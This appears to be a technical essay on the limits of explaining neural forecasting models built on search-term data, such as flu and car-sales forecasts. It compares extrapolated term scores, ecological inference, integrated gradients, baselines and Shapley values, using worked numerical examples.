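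Xu and colleagues also found that the networks recovered even a linear relationship well only if the training data covered all directions. Errors outside the data were much larger when they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to a single sign. Mixes of millions of searches probably cover only a small range of directions, so even if every search term had a fixed rate, CoSMo might not recover it.

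Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best single guess without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed constants dominated the output. In the two-term example, the best constant guess by squared error is 0.04, so A and B would both score about 0.04 and the ranking would disappear. If CoSMo behaves like this, a middling score may mean only that a term is unlike anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network.

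An analyst also cannot safely infer a network's behaviour from its components. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a test of a network built from GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The network's output diverged on both sides, even though a single unit keeps growing on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

### The same problem in elections

Researchers have known since at least 1950 that patterns in aggregate data can be misleading about individuals. Estimating individual behaviour from aggregates is called ecological inference, and its standard use is to estimate how racial groups vote when officials publish only totals for each area. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) describes a simple approach, which is to plot a candidate's vote share in each county against the Black share of its population, fit a line,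 and extend it to a hypothetical county that is 100% Black. Scoring a single search term extends the forecasting model in much the same way, to a day when every search is for that term.

The line can point in the wrong direction. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who voted in the 1968 presidential election said they voted for the segregationist George Wallace. But in North Carolina he did best in the counties with larger Black populations, where his support among white voters was higher. The extended line would therefore suggest that Black voters favoured him. A search term can mislead in the same way if its share rises in weeks when other searches are more likely to come from people with flu. A linear model would have the same problem.

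The fitted line can also extend too far beyond the data. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on North Carolina's public voter files, which record each person's race and party. Only 3 of the 2,465 precincts were more than 95% Black. The share of registered Democrats was 54 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters, but one widely used method estimated a gap of 72 points. In a Wisconsin congressional district, a fitted line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had supported the Republican candidate for the House, an impossible value like the −0.06 in the two-term example. They point out that estimates become unstable when areas differ little in their mix or when the group is a small minority everywhere. A rare search term has both problems, since it may never exceed one search in a million.

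They also show that when groups are aggregated, the total must be linear in the groups' shares if each group's behaviour does not depend on the mix around it. For car sales, if every search for a term had the same chance of leading to a sale, total sales would be linear in the search counts. A non-linear network could still do better than a linear model if the 512 numbers lose information that the network partly makes up for. It could also do better because the chance of a sale changes with the mix of searches, in which case no single score for a term can be correct in every week.

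Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning from Aggregate Observations* that a model can recover individual values from averages if the items are independent and the model predicts a value for each item separately, then averages the predictions. In their tests, the model was trained on only the average outcome for each group of four items. On a dataset about power plants, its mean squared error for individual items was 12.8, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on every individual outcome. Treating the group's average as the value for each item gave an error of 170.

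CoSMo instead averages the embeddings first and then applies the network. Applying the network to each term before averaging would make each term's score part of the forecast, even with a non-linear network. But the sum over terms would no longer simplify, so training would again need the computation that SLaM avoids. Random groups of four also vary much more in their mix than days with millions of searches.

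Flaxman, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) used a procedure very close to Mulc and Steele's in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Election using ecological inference and distribution regression*. They averaged the embeddings of residents in each of 979 areas, fitted a model to the election results, and then fed in the average for a subgroup, such as the women in an area. But they also added 249 subgroups from state exit polls to the training data, so the model had some examples of this kind of input. It still produced some implausible results, such as an estimate that Trump won 93% of the two-party vote among veterans with a disability rating of at least 10%. Search data have no equivalent of an exit poll unless someone can link individual searches to later purchases or diagnoses.

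A more cautious approach is to report every value that the totals allow, which *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) calls the method of bounds. In week 1 of the example, the 60 searches for A produced at most 6 sales, so A's conversion rate that week was at most 0.10 and cannot have been 0.12, the straight-line network's score. But if a term has fewer searches than there are sales, the bounds run from 0 to 1 and rule nothing out.

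### The case for the scores

The two-term example is a harder case than real search data in one respect. A and B are perpendicular, so nothing the network learns about one carries over to the other. Real search terms have thousands of near neighbours, including their own misspellings. Each spelling of "flu symptoms" may only ever make up a small share of a day's searches, but their combined share can be large, and it rises and falls with the season. The network can learn from those changes and will tend to give all the spellings similar scores. Terms near the centre of the topic also need less extrapolation, because winter search embeddings lie nearest to clusters about flu.

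Mulc and Steele also penalise large weights during training, and they choose the penalty's strength by validation error. Smaller weights make it harder for *P* to change abruptly, so the flat and straight continuations are more likely than the one that turns back. A scores higher than B in both, so the penalty is a fair reason to trust the order of the scores. It is a weaker reason to trust their size, because the flat network's products sum to 4.4 instead of 6.

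The penalty may also rule out less than one would hope. The turning-back network's steepest slope is less than a fifth greater than the minimum needed to fit the two observed weeks. And the contrast in scores between the neighbouring "4runner" and "awd vs. 4wd" clusters shows that the car model's *P* can change quickly over short distances.

The best experimental evidence comes from a test in which Mulc and Steele applied a model fitted to national data to individual states. They gave this version, which did not use search volume, each state's search embeddings for the 2022–23 season, but had never trained it on state flu rates.

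| Training data | Applied to | Correlation with official rates | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | States | .78 | 55% |
| States | States | .83 | 32% |
| National | National | .99 | 12% |
| States | National | .99 | 11% |

The correlation of .78 is close to that of a model trained on the states themselves. *P*'s estimates evidently keep some of their ordering when the mix of searches differs from the national one, which would be unlikely if *P* behaved arbitrarily outside its training data. The sizes of the estimates were much less reliable, with an average error of 55%.

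This is limited evidence about single terms. A state's searches are still a mix of a great many terms, and probably much closer to the national mix than any one term is. Flu is also seasonal in every state, so the estimates of a model that had learned only to distinguish winter searches from summer ones would still correlate with state rates.

The model trained on states transferred better to the nation, where it was slightly more accurate than the model trained on national data. Mulc and Steele suggest that it benefited from having more examples and an easier task. It may also have helped that the national mix is a blend of the state mixes, and so probably lies within the range of the training inputs. A model trained on national data has to extrapolate to make forecasts for a state, and has to extrapolate much further when its input is a single search term.

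### Checks on the published models

Mulc and Steele could find out how much these problems matter without training another model. They already rank the terms by score, so they could multiply each score by the term's count, add up the products for each week, and compare the totals with the forecasts before any multipliers are applied. The ranking would not be affected if the totals were always 20% too high, but it would be a serious warning if they rose when the forecasts fell. This happens with the turning-back network in the example, where the total goes from 4.2 to 5.8 as the forecast drops from 6 to 2. Passing the check would not prove that each score is right, because errors in millions of terms can cancel out.

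They could compare rankings across random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and other random choices in training, using the 40 training runs behind their published chart of national flu forecasts. If the runs agree on the forecasts but rank the terms differently, the data do not determine the ranking. Matching rankings would be weaker evidence, since 40 networks of the same design may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. D'Amour and colleagues describe this kind of retraining as a conservative test because it samples only some of the models that fit the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for deliberately learning several models that fit the same data but behave differently outside it.

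The distance between single terms and the training data is just as easy to measure. For each term, an analyst would find the nearest search embedding in the training data and compare the angle between them with the angles between ordinary weeks. There is also a shortcut for the average search. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, and averaging it over all the searches in a week gives

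(1/*V*) Σ *v(s)* · *e(s)*·γ* = ‖γ‖ / *V*

Building the search embeddings already gives both numbers on the right-hand side. A ratio near 1 would mean that most searches lie close to the week's search embedding, and a ratio near 0 would mean that they lie almost at right angles to it. In the two-term example, the ratio is 0.72.

If most terms are far from the data, an analyst can still test small changes to an ordinary week. For example, *P* is 0.04 for an even mix of A and B. Adding a few searches for A raises *P* in all three networks, because the new mix still lies between the two observed weeks. The revised score in *NNN* works the same way if the amount it adds to the average search embedding is small enough to stay within the range of the data.

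## Attributing a forecast to search terms with gradients

The gradient for a search term *s* is the rate at which the forecast changes as the count *v(s)* rises and all other counts stay the same. Standard software computes gradients with little computation because training a neural network already requires them. Gradients describe how the forecast responds to small changes in a week's actual searches, whereas Mulc and Steele's term scores describe a day on which people search for only one thing.

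### From slopes to contributions

The plain gradient, ∂*F*/∂*v(s)* for a forecast *F*, measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A term that nobody searched for this week can have a large gradient, even though it contributed nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the count gives such a term an attribution of zero, and in a linear model the product is exactly the term's contribution, *wv*. In a neural network, the gradient may change between a count of zero and this week's count, so the product may differ from the term's contribution.

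In the fever-and-cough network, this counts the interaction twice, as removing one term at a time does. Let *f* and *c* be the rises in searches for fever and cough, from 0 for no rise to 1 for the full rise, and suppose the estimated ILI rate is 1 + 4*fc* percent. When *f* and *c* are both 1, each slope is 4, so the products of slope and rise add up to eight percentage points, but the estimate has risen by only four.

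Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017, which replace the slope at one point with an average slope. The analyst chooses a baseline *v′*, moves all the counts in a straight line from the baseline to the week's actual counts, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG(*s*) = (*v(s)* − *v′(s)*) · ∫₀¹ *g*ₛ(*v′* + *t*(*v* − *v′*)) d*t*

Here *g*ₛ is the gradient for term *s*, and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual week. On each small step along the path, the forecast changes by each term's gradient times the change in its count, summed over all terms. These changes add up to *F*(*v*) − *F*(*v′*), so the method has the completeness property. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points.

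In the fever-and-cough network, both slopes grow from 0 to 4 along the path and average 2, so each term gets two points. This even split depends on how the network responds when the terms have only partly risen. A network that computes 1 + 4*f*²*c* gives the same output when each term has risen either fully or not at all, but integrated gradients would give fever 2.67 points and cough 1.33. Shapley values, which compare forecasts with and without groups of inputs, would give each term two points in both networks. Both methods satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not determine how to divide an interaction.

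### What the baseline changes

Attributions that add up to a difference between two forecasts explain only that difference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Mamalakis and colleagues, whose network estimates the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025, the difference is only 0.3°C, and all the attributions are small.

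Zero is the usual baseline for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), which adapts integrated gradients to time-series classifiers. It is a natural choice where it represents "the absence of signal", as *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the baseline for heart recordings. But the meaning of zero depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Many forecasters standardise each input by subtracting its mean, so zero represents the average input. The same code can therefore compare a given week either with a week that had no searches or with an average week.

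Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, looked for a baseline input that made their network forecast normal temperatures. The network predicts how far temperatures will depart from climatology, the long-term average, so an output of zero means normal temperatures. They took the lowest and highest values of every input in their evaluation data, drew a line from the all-lowest input to the all-highest, and used the point on it whose forecast was closest to zero. The attributions then explain why the network forecast unusual temperatures instead of normal ones. For example, soil moisture below 7 cm gained importance at longer lead times and mattered much more for extreme heat than for temperature in general.

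This baseline, however, places every input the same fraction of the way between its own extremes, a combination that is not average weather and may never occur. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the attributions, which removes their signs, so they no longer add up to the difference from the baseline. A flu modeller who wanted a neutral baseline could instead use searches from a real week when the ILI rate was near average.

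### The gradient of a CoSMo forecast

Mulc and Steele do not report gradients, but the derivation below needs only their formula. With all multipliers set to 1, CoSMo's forecast is *V* · *P*(γ*). One more search for a term raises the volume *V* by one and turns the search embedding γ* slightly towards the term's own embedding, *e(s)*. The combined effect is

∂*ŷ*/∂*v(s)* = *P*(γ*) + (*V*/‖γ‖) · ∇*P*(γ*) · *e*⊥(*s*)

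where ∇*P* is the gradient of the network with respect to its 512 inputs, and

*e*⊥(*s*) = *e(s)* − (γ* · *e(s)*) γ*

is the part of the term's embedding at right angles to the search embedding. (In matrix notation, it is *e(s)* multiplied by the identity matrix minus the outer product of γ* with itself.)

The first part of the effect, *P*(γ*), is the same for every term, because any extra search adds to the volume. The second part depends on how the term changes the mix of searches. The ratio ‖γ‖/*V* measures how closely the week's searches point in one direction, so its inverse, the factor *V*/‖γ‖, gives the second part more weight when the searches are more varied.

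Within a week, only *e(s)* differs between terms, so a term's effect is a constant plus the dot product of its embedding with 512 fixed weights. The linear model in Mulc and Steele's appendix is similar, but here the weights change from week to week and the effect can be negative. An analyst can compute the gradient of *P* once per week and then needs only one dot product for each of the ten million terms.

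Multiplying each effect by the term's count gives contributions that add up exactly to the forecast. The first parts add up to *V* · *P*(γ*), which is the whole forecast. The second parts add up to zero because the count-weighted embeddings add up to γ, which has no component at right angles to itself. This is an instance of Euler's theorem for functions that are homogeneous of degree one, which here means that doubling every count doubles the forecast. The result holds if volume enters the formula unscaled, which Mulc and Steele describe as the typical set-up.

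Count times gradient also equals integrated gradients with a baseline of no searches. The path from zero to the actual week scales all counts equally, which changes the volume but not the mix, so the gradient stays constant. The mix is undefined at zero searches, but the forecast approaches zero as the volume does. In most networks, a path from zero passes through inputs unlike any in the training data, but in CoSMo, *P* receives the week's observed mix at every point on the path.

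In the example with two search terms, the forecast for a week with 50 searches for A and 50 for B is 4 sales, with contributions of 7.07 from A and −3.07 from B. These contributions are the same for all three networks, which differ only outside the observed range. The linear model that fits the two observed weeks gives almost the same contributions, 7 and −3, while the networks' scores for A range from 0.01 to 0.12.

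One more search for B adds 0.04 sales to the forecast by raising search volume, but it also moves the mix of searches towards that of week 2, when fewer searches led to sales, which lowers the forecast by 0.10. The net effect is −0.06 per search, or −3.07 for 50 searches. The negative contribution comes from this change in mix, so it does not mean that searching for B prevents sales.

If every search for B were removed, leaving only 50 searches for A, the three versions of the network would forecast 6, 3 and 0.5 sales, not 7.07. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can usually predict what happens when a term that makes up a millionth of all searches is removed, but it cannot do so for a term that makes up half of them.

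Mulc and Steele also trained versions without volume, in which the forecast is just *P*(γ*). Doubling every count leaves this forecast unchanged, so the contributions add up to zero. In the example, the forecast is 4% and the contributions are +5.07 and −5.07 percentage points. They describe only the mix of searches, showing which terms raised the forecast and which lowered it, but do not explain the 4% itself. Integrated gradients from a baseline of no searches do not exist for this version because the slopes grow without limit as the counts approach zero, so the baseline has to be another week.

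Gradients are less reliable at the edge of the data. Week 1 of the example, with 60 searches for A and 40 for B, has the largest share of A in the training data. One more search for A raises the forecast by 0.14 sales in the network that continues straight on and by 0.06 in the flat one. It lowers the forecast by 0.005 in the network that turns back, if *P* falls in a straight line. The weeks that health officials most want explained, such as the peak of a severe season, are likely to be at the edge of the data too.

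### The same week against three baselines

An analyst can also compare the even week with other weeks. Suppose the average week has 50 searches for each term, and the same week last year matched week 2, with 40 searches for A and 60 for B.

| Baseline | Change in forecast | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No searches | 0 to 4 | 7.07 | −3.07 |
| Average week | 4 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
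| Same week last year | 2 to 4 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Extra searches for B lower the forecast in both comparisons, but B's attribution is negative when the baseline is no searches and positive when it is last year's searches. There were 50 searches for B, 10 fewer than last year, and that drop helped to raise the forecast relative to last year's baseline. A reader who sees only "B: +0.60" might easily conclude that searches for B are a sign of higher sales.

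For most purposes, the same week last year or an average week is a more useful baseline than no searches, because people rarely need to know why a flu forecast is higher than it would be if nobody searched for anything. A baseline of no searches also favours popular terms, because every search receives the common amount *P*(γ*), whatever it is about.

The drawback is that the path now changes the mix of searches. In the example, the path stays within the observed range, but a path from a July week to a January week passes through blends of summer and winter searches. Some of these blends may look like spring or autumn weeks, but others may not resemble any week. The analyst can check by measuring how far the blends are from the search embeddings in the training data.

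### Gradients in other forecasting models

In 2020, Ismail and colleagues tested gradient methods and several others on artificial time series in which they knew which inputs mattered and when. The methods often failed to identify both the important inputs and the times at which they mattered. They did better when the researchers scored the time steps first and then the inputs within each step. This problem matters less for CoSMo, which receives one summary of the searches at a time, than for models such as *NNN*, which looks back over previous weeks.

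Small changes to the input can also change gradients a lot. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports this for a weather network that feeds its own forecasts back in as inputs. After such changes, the location of the largest gradient shifted three to four times as far for the fifth step ahead as for the first, although the relative prediction error stayed below 1.5% in both cases. CoSMo does not reuse its own forecasts, which removes one source of this instability.

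Higgs and colleagues compared a neural network's gradients with the true gradients of the system it was trained to forecast. That system was Lorenz-63, three equations that describe a simple chaotic process. The network forecast its state a short time ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because they knew the equations, they could calculate how sensitive the system was to each variable at each point, and from this compute reference values for gradient times input and integrated gradients.

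Signed attributions from the plain gradient and gradient times input were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). The sizes of attributions from gradient times input and integrated gradients correlated strongly with the references meant for each method (0.86 to 0.99), but much less with a reference meant for a different kind of method (0.19 to 0.33). A disagreement between two gradient methods therefore does not prove that either is wrong, because they measure different things.

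Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's gradients tended to be least accurate in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can be wrong about the effect of each variable and still forecast well. The gradients still describe the network correctly, but the network has failed to learn the real system. Something similar could happen with search data during quiet summer weeks, when a network with almost any gradients would forecast the low, steady flu rate well.

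### Putting error bars on attributions

In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) used integrated gradients to explain two neural networks that nowcast Singapore's GDP growth. The inputs were about 70 economic and social indicators rather than search terms, but the study, unlike most, estimated how uncertain the attributions were. Attolico resampled the training data in blocks of four quarters to preserve seasonal patterns, retrained the network on each new dataset and recalculated the attributions. Repeating this, typically 1,000 times, gave a 95% interval for each indicator's attribution.

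Industrial production ranked first in both networks. Its average importance was 0.67, with an interval 0.50 wide, in the gated recurrent unit, a network that carries information forward from one quarter to the next. Gross operating surplus followed at 0.41 and unit labour cost at 0.35, with intervals about 0.3 wide, so the order of those two is far from certain. In the ordinary multilayer network, the interval was wider than the average importance for all of the top ten indicators.

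These intervals measure how much the attributions depend on the particular data and training run, not whether the attributions are faithful. For example, a method that always gave the first input column the same score would have an interval of width zero, whatever the model had learned. Mulc and Steele could still apply the same procedure to search terms to test how much a ranking depends on the training data as well as the random seed.

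Attolico's linear models suggest that correlated inputs are one reason for wide intervals. In the Lasso, the average weight was 1.68 for employee compensation and −1.66 for unit labour cost, both with intervals more than 3 wide. Large, opposite and unstable weights are typical of two inputs that move together. A neural network can have the same problem, but it would not be visible in a table of weights.

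### Credit for an input that makes no difference

A 2026 paper turns this problem into a short proof. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers models that predict the next value of a series from the last two, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Suppose that *x*₂ always equals δ*x*₁ in real data, and compare two models:

*f*₁ = β*x*₂

*f*₃ = β*x*₂ + *c*(*x*₂ − δ*x*₁)

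The bracket in *f*₃ is zero for all realistic data, so both models make the same forecast on such data. But the gradient of *f*₃ with respect to *x*₁ is −*c*δ, which is not zero, because it measures how the forecast changes when *x*₁ changes and *x*₂ does not, a situation that never occurs in real data.

The paper tests four gradient methods on these models and on *f*₂ = β*x*₂ + *c**x*₁. For *f*₂, the data include random variation so that *x*₁ and *x*₂ can differ. The table gives the average importance of *x*₁.

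| Method | *f*₁ (does not use *x*₁) | *f*₂ (uses *x*₁) | *f*₃ (*x*₁ cancels out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy inputs) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All four methods give *x*₁ half as much importance in *f*₃ as in *f*₂. This is an error under the paper's principle that models which agree on all realistic data should have the same attributions.

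The principle is reasonable, but the paper's conclusion that only *x*₂ matters does not follow from it. Since *x*₂ always equals δ*x*₁, each value determines the other, and *f*₁ could just as well be written βδ*x*₁. The paper considers an input irrelevant if it adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. By that test, *x*₂ is irrelevant too, which leaves no input to explain the forecast. The appendix also states that a nonzero average gradient proves that a model depends on an input, but *f*₃ is a counterexample.

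Whether the gradient of *f*₃ is wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. It correctly describes the formula, including its behaviour on inputs that have not occurred yet. If a pandemic broke the link between *x*₁ and *x*₂, the two models would give different forecasts, and the analyst could have foreseen this from the gradient. But as an explanation of last week's forecast, the gradient attributes to *x*₁ an influence that no past data could reveal.

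In realistic data, the total attribution to the two inputs is the same for both models, so it is reliable even though the split between them is arbitrary. In *f*₃, input times gradient gives −*c*δ*x*₁ for the first input and (β + *c*)*x*₂ for the second, which add up to β*x*₂ in such data, whatever the value of *c*. If β is 1, the two contributions are −5 and 6 times *x*₂ when *c* is 5, and 0 and 1 times *x*₂ when *c* is 0.

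CoSMo's gradients can have the same problem, even though they are taken at an observed mix of searches. The national flu model was trained on roughly 200 weekly ILI rates. If each week supplies one search embedding, the differences between weeks cover at most about 200 of the 512 dimensions. In all other directions, the slope of *P* comes from the network's design, its random starting weights and the penalty on large weights, not from flu data. This problem doesn't appear in the two-term example because its mixes can vary in only one direction, which the two observed weeks cover.

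As with the term scores, similar embeddings provide some protection, because CoSMo's gradient gives all the spellings of "flu symptoms" similar effects per search. Terms with different meanings that follow the same seasons have no such protection. An analyst can add up the contributions of all the terms that rise and fall together, and the total will be more trustworthy than any single term's contribution. In a flu model with an unfiltered vocabulary, though, the group that rises every winter would include searches about basketball as well as flu symptoms.

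## Attributing a forecast to search terms with Shapley values

A gradient describes how the forecast changes when people search for a term slightly more often. An analyst may instead want to know what a whole block of searches contributed, such as every search for "fever" in a week. The analyst can remove the block and recompute the forecast, but the change depends on which other searches remain. In the fever-and-cough network, removing the rise in "fever" lowers the estimate by four percentage points if searches for "cough" are also up, and has no effect if they are not. Shapley values average the block's effect over all combinations of the other searches.

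### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a forecast, the players are the search terms, and the winnings are the difference between the forecast and what the model would predict with every term absent. Start with all terms absent, put them back one at a time in some order, and record how much each one changes the forecast. A term's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For *n* terms, this comes to

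φ(*s*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*F*(*S* ∪ {*s*}) − *F*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other terms, |*S*| is the number of terms in the set, and *F*(*S*) is the forecast when only those terms are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the terms in which exactly the terms in *S* come before *s*.

The changes add up to the whole difference in every order, so their averages do too, which gives Shapley values the completeness property. A term that never changes the forecast gets zero, and two terms with the same effect in every situation get equal values. If a forecast is the sum of two models' outputs, a term's value is the sum of its values in each model. Shapley values are the only attribution rule with all four properties, which is the main argument for using them.

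The argument assumes that *F*(*S*) is already defined. A forecasting model has no setting for a missing input, so someone has to decide what to feed in instead. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that the uniqueness proof does not determine what to use.

Lundberg and Lee made the approach popular with SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing attribution methods share one additive form, and proposed Shapley values as the measure that these methods approximate. They also reported user studies in which SHAP matched human intuition better than several alternatives. These studies are evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible, but a method could match human intuition without being faithful to the model.

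### Why millions of terms have to be grouped

The exact formula requires a forecast for every set of terms. With 20 terms there are about a million sets, and each further term doubles the number. Analysts therefore draw some orders at random and average each term's changes over those orders, which takes *n* + 1 forecasts per order for *n* terms. For CoSMo's ten million car-related terms, 1,000 orders would require about ten billion forecasts to explain one week in one region. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, fits a weighted linear regression to the forecasts for a sample of sets, but it still requires at least as many forecasts as there are terms.

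The practical solution is to group the terms, for example by clustering their embeddings, and to remove or restore each group as a whole. Computing exact Shapley values for ten groups requires only 1,024 forecasts. However, removing a group that contains a large share of all searches greatly changes the search mix.

### Three networks with the same forecasts

In the two-term example, the even week has 50 searches for A, 50 for B and a forecast of 4 sales. A count of zero represents an absent term. In the network that continues straight on, 50 searches for A alone would give a forecast of 6, and 50 for B alone would give 0. The terms can be added in two orders. Adding A first assigns 6 to A and −2 to B, while adding B first assigns 0 to B and 4 to A. The averages are 5 for A and −1 for B.

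| Network | Forecast, A alone | Forecast, B alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Flat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Turning back | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The networks give the same forecast for every observed mix, but A's Shapley value is larger than the whole forecast in one network and zero in another. The values differ only because the networks give different forecasts for A alone and B alone, which no data constrain.

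We can't use completeness to decide which attribution to believe, because each pair sums to 4, as would 2 and 2 or 100 and −96. Checking that the attributions add up to the forecast doesn't show whether they describe how the network responds to searches for A and B.

The problem is much smaller with a realistic baseline. If the baseline for the even week is the same week last year, when the counts were 40 and 60 and the forecast was 2, the Shapley values are 1.40 for A and 0.60 for B in all three networks. These match the integrated gradients values to two decimals. Every combination of the two weeks' counts has a mix inside the observed range, so the networks don't have to extrapolate.

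The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the searches. Suppose that A and B each have two spellings with identical embeddings and 25 searches per spelling. Treat the four spellings as separate players, then add up the values for each term:

| Network | A and B as two players | A and B as four spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 5, −1 | 5.62, −1.62 |
| Flat | 3, 1 | 3.67, 0.33 |
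| Turning back | 0, 4 | 1.03, 2.97 |

The networks and the searches have not changed. As the number of spellings grows, the totals in all three networks approach 7.07 and −3.07, the contributions that count times gradient gave for this week. This happens because a random half of many small terms has almost the same mix as the full week. Nearly every forecast in the average then uses a mix close to the observed one, and single-term weeks barely affect the result.

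This suggests that for CoSMo, which has millions of terms, none dominant, term-by-term Shapley values from a baseline of no searches would be close to count times gradient, which takes far less computation. Grouping many terms together reintroduces the extrapolation. An analyst who reports that "used cars" contributed 3,000 sales should therefore also report the other groups, because grouping the same searches differently could change that number.

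### What to put in place of a missing term

Most software fills in a missing input with values from the data rather than with zero. Independent replacement draws these values without regard to the inputs that are present, which gives what the literature calls interventional (or marginal) Shapley values. Conditional replacement draws values that are likely given those inputs, which gives observational (or conditional) Shapley values.

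Independent and conditional replacement give different Shapley values for week 1 of the two observed weeks in the example. That week had 60 searches for A, 40 for B and a forecast of 6 sales, against an average of 4, so there are 2 sales to explain. Under independent replacement, a missing count for B is equally likely to be 40 or 60, regardless of A's count. The average forecast is 5.4 when only A's count is known and 4.6 when only B's is known, which gives Shapley values of 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Under conditional replacement, a week with 60 searches for A must have had 40 for B, and vice versa. The forecast is therefore 6 when either count is known, so A and B get 1 each.

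Both answers use only mixes inside the observed range, and all three networks agree on them. But independent replacement also uses a week with 60 searches for each term, or 120 in total, although every observed week had 100. This is harmless with two terms, but with hundreds of terms that rise and fall together, independent replacement produces weeks in which searches for "flu symptoms" are at their January peak while searches for "fever" are at their July low. Critics object that the method evaluates a model on inputs that could not occur.

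Conditional replacement avoids such inputs, but it can credit terms that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues showed this with a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with inputs the model used. They think this can help detect bias, since a model may rely indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

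In a simulation, Chen and colleagues explained the output of the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ when every input equals 1 and each input's mean is 0. Independent replacement gives the inputs Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3, however they are correlated. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, conditional replacement gives them values of 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, and the difference between the two inputs' weights disappears from the explanation.

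For flu models, that difference can be what an analyst most needs to see. Suppose one model uses only searches for "flu symptoms", another uses only searches for "nba injury report", and the two search volumes are perfectly correlated. Conditional replacement splits the credit equally between the terms in both models. The explanation of the second model then looks partly reasonable, although that model would miss a pandemic that started in spring. Independent replacement gives all the credit to the term each model uses.

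Conditional replacement gives the same attributions to models that agree on all realistic data, as the principle behind the 2026 paper on marginal influence methods requires. It can't distinguish the flu model from the basketball model, because the two agree on all realistic data.

Researchers disagree about whether to replace inputs independently or conditionally. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost all uses because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for risk management because the independent version can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated inputs. The survey also describes a compromise that replaces inputs independently but allows only realistic combinations. It mentions an earlier catalogue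 of four definitions of "Shapley values", so a forecaster's SHAP values are not fully specified unless the replacement rule is named.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example supporting each option. In the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by Shapley value and set the top-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent replacement. The test is somewhat circular, because setting one characteristic to its average while leaving the rest alone is a form of independent replacement.

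The second case used 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. Here conditional replacement found more of the 40. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others, so spreading credit among correlated genes helped recover those the model had missed. This is useful in biology, where the aim is to learn about the genes regardless of which ones the model uses.

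A claim about how a neural network produces its forecasts belongs with the first case, so independent replacement is the better choice, provided the analyst checks how far the combined inputs lie from real weeks. Grouping terms that rise together helps, because a group's searches are then all present or all missing. Conditional replacement would also be hard with search data, because even 1,000 terms have about 500,000 pairwise correlations, and the national flu model has only about 200 weeks of data.

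### What no complete attribution can guarantee

A Shapley value does not reliably predict how the forecast would change if an input changed, though people often read it that way. They take a positive value for "cough" to mean that more searches for "cough" would raise the forecast, and a value of zero to mean that the forecast would not move. Both readings are wrong in the even week. In the flat network, B has a Shapley value of 1, but one more search for B lowers the forecast by 0.06. In the network that turns back, A has a value of 0, but one more search for A raises the forecast by 0.14.

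Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are unavoidable for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Methods in this class are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

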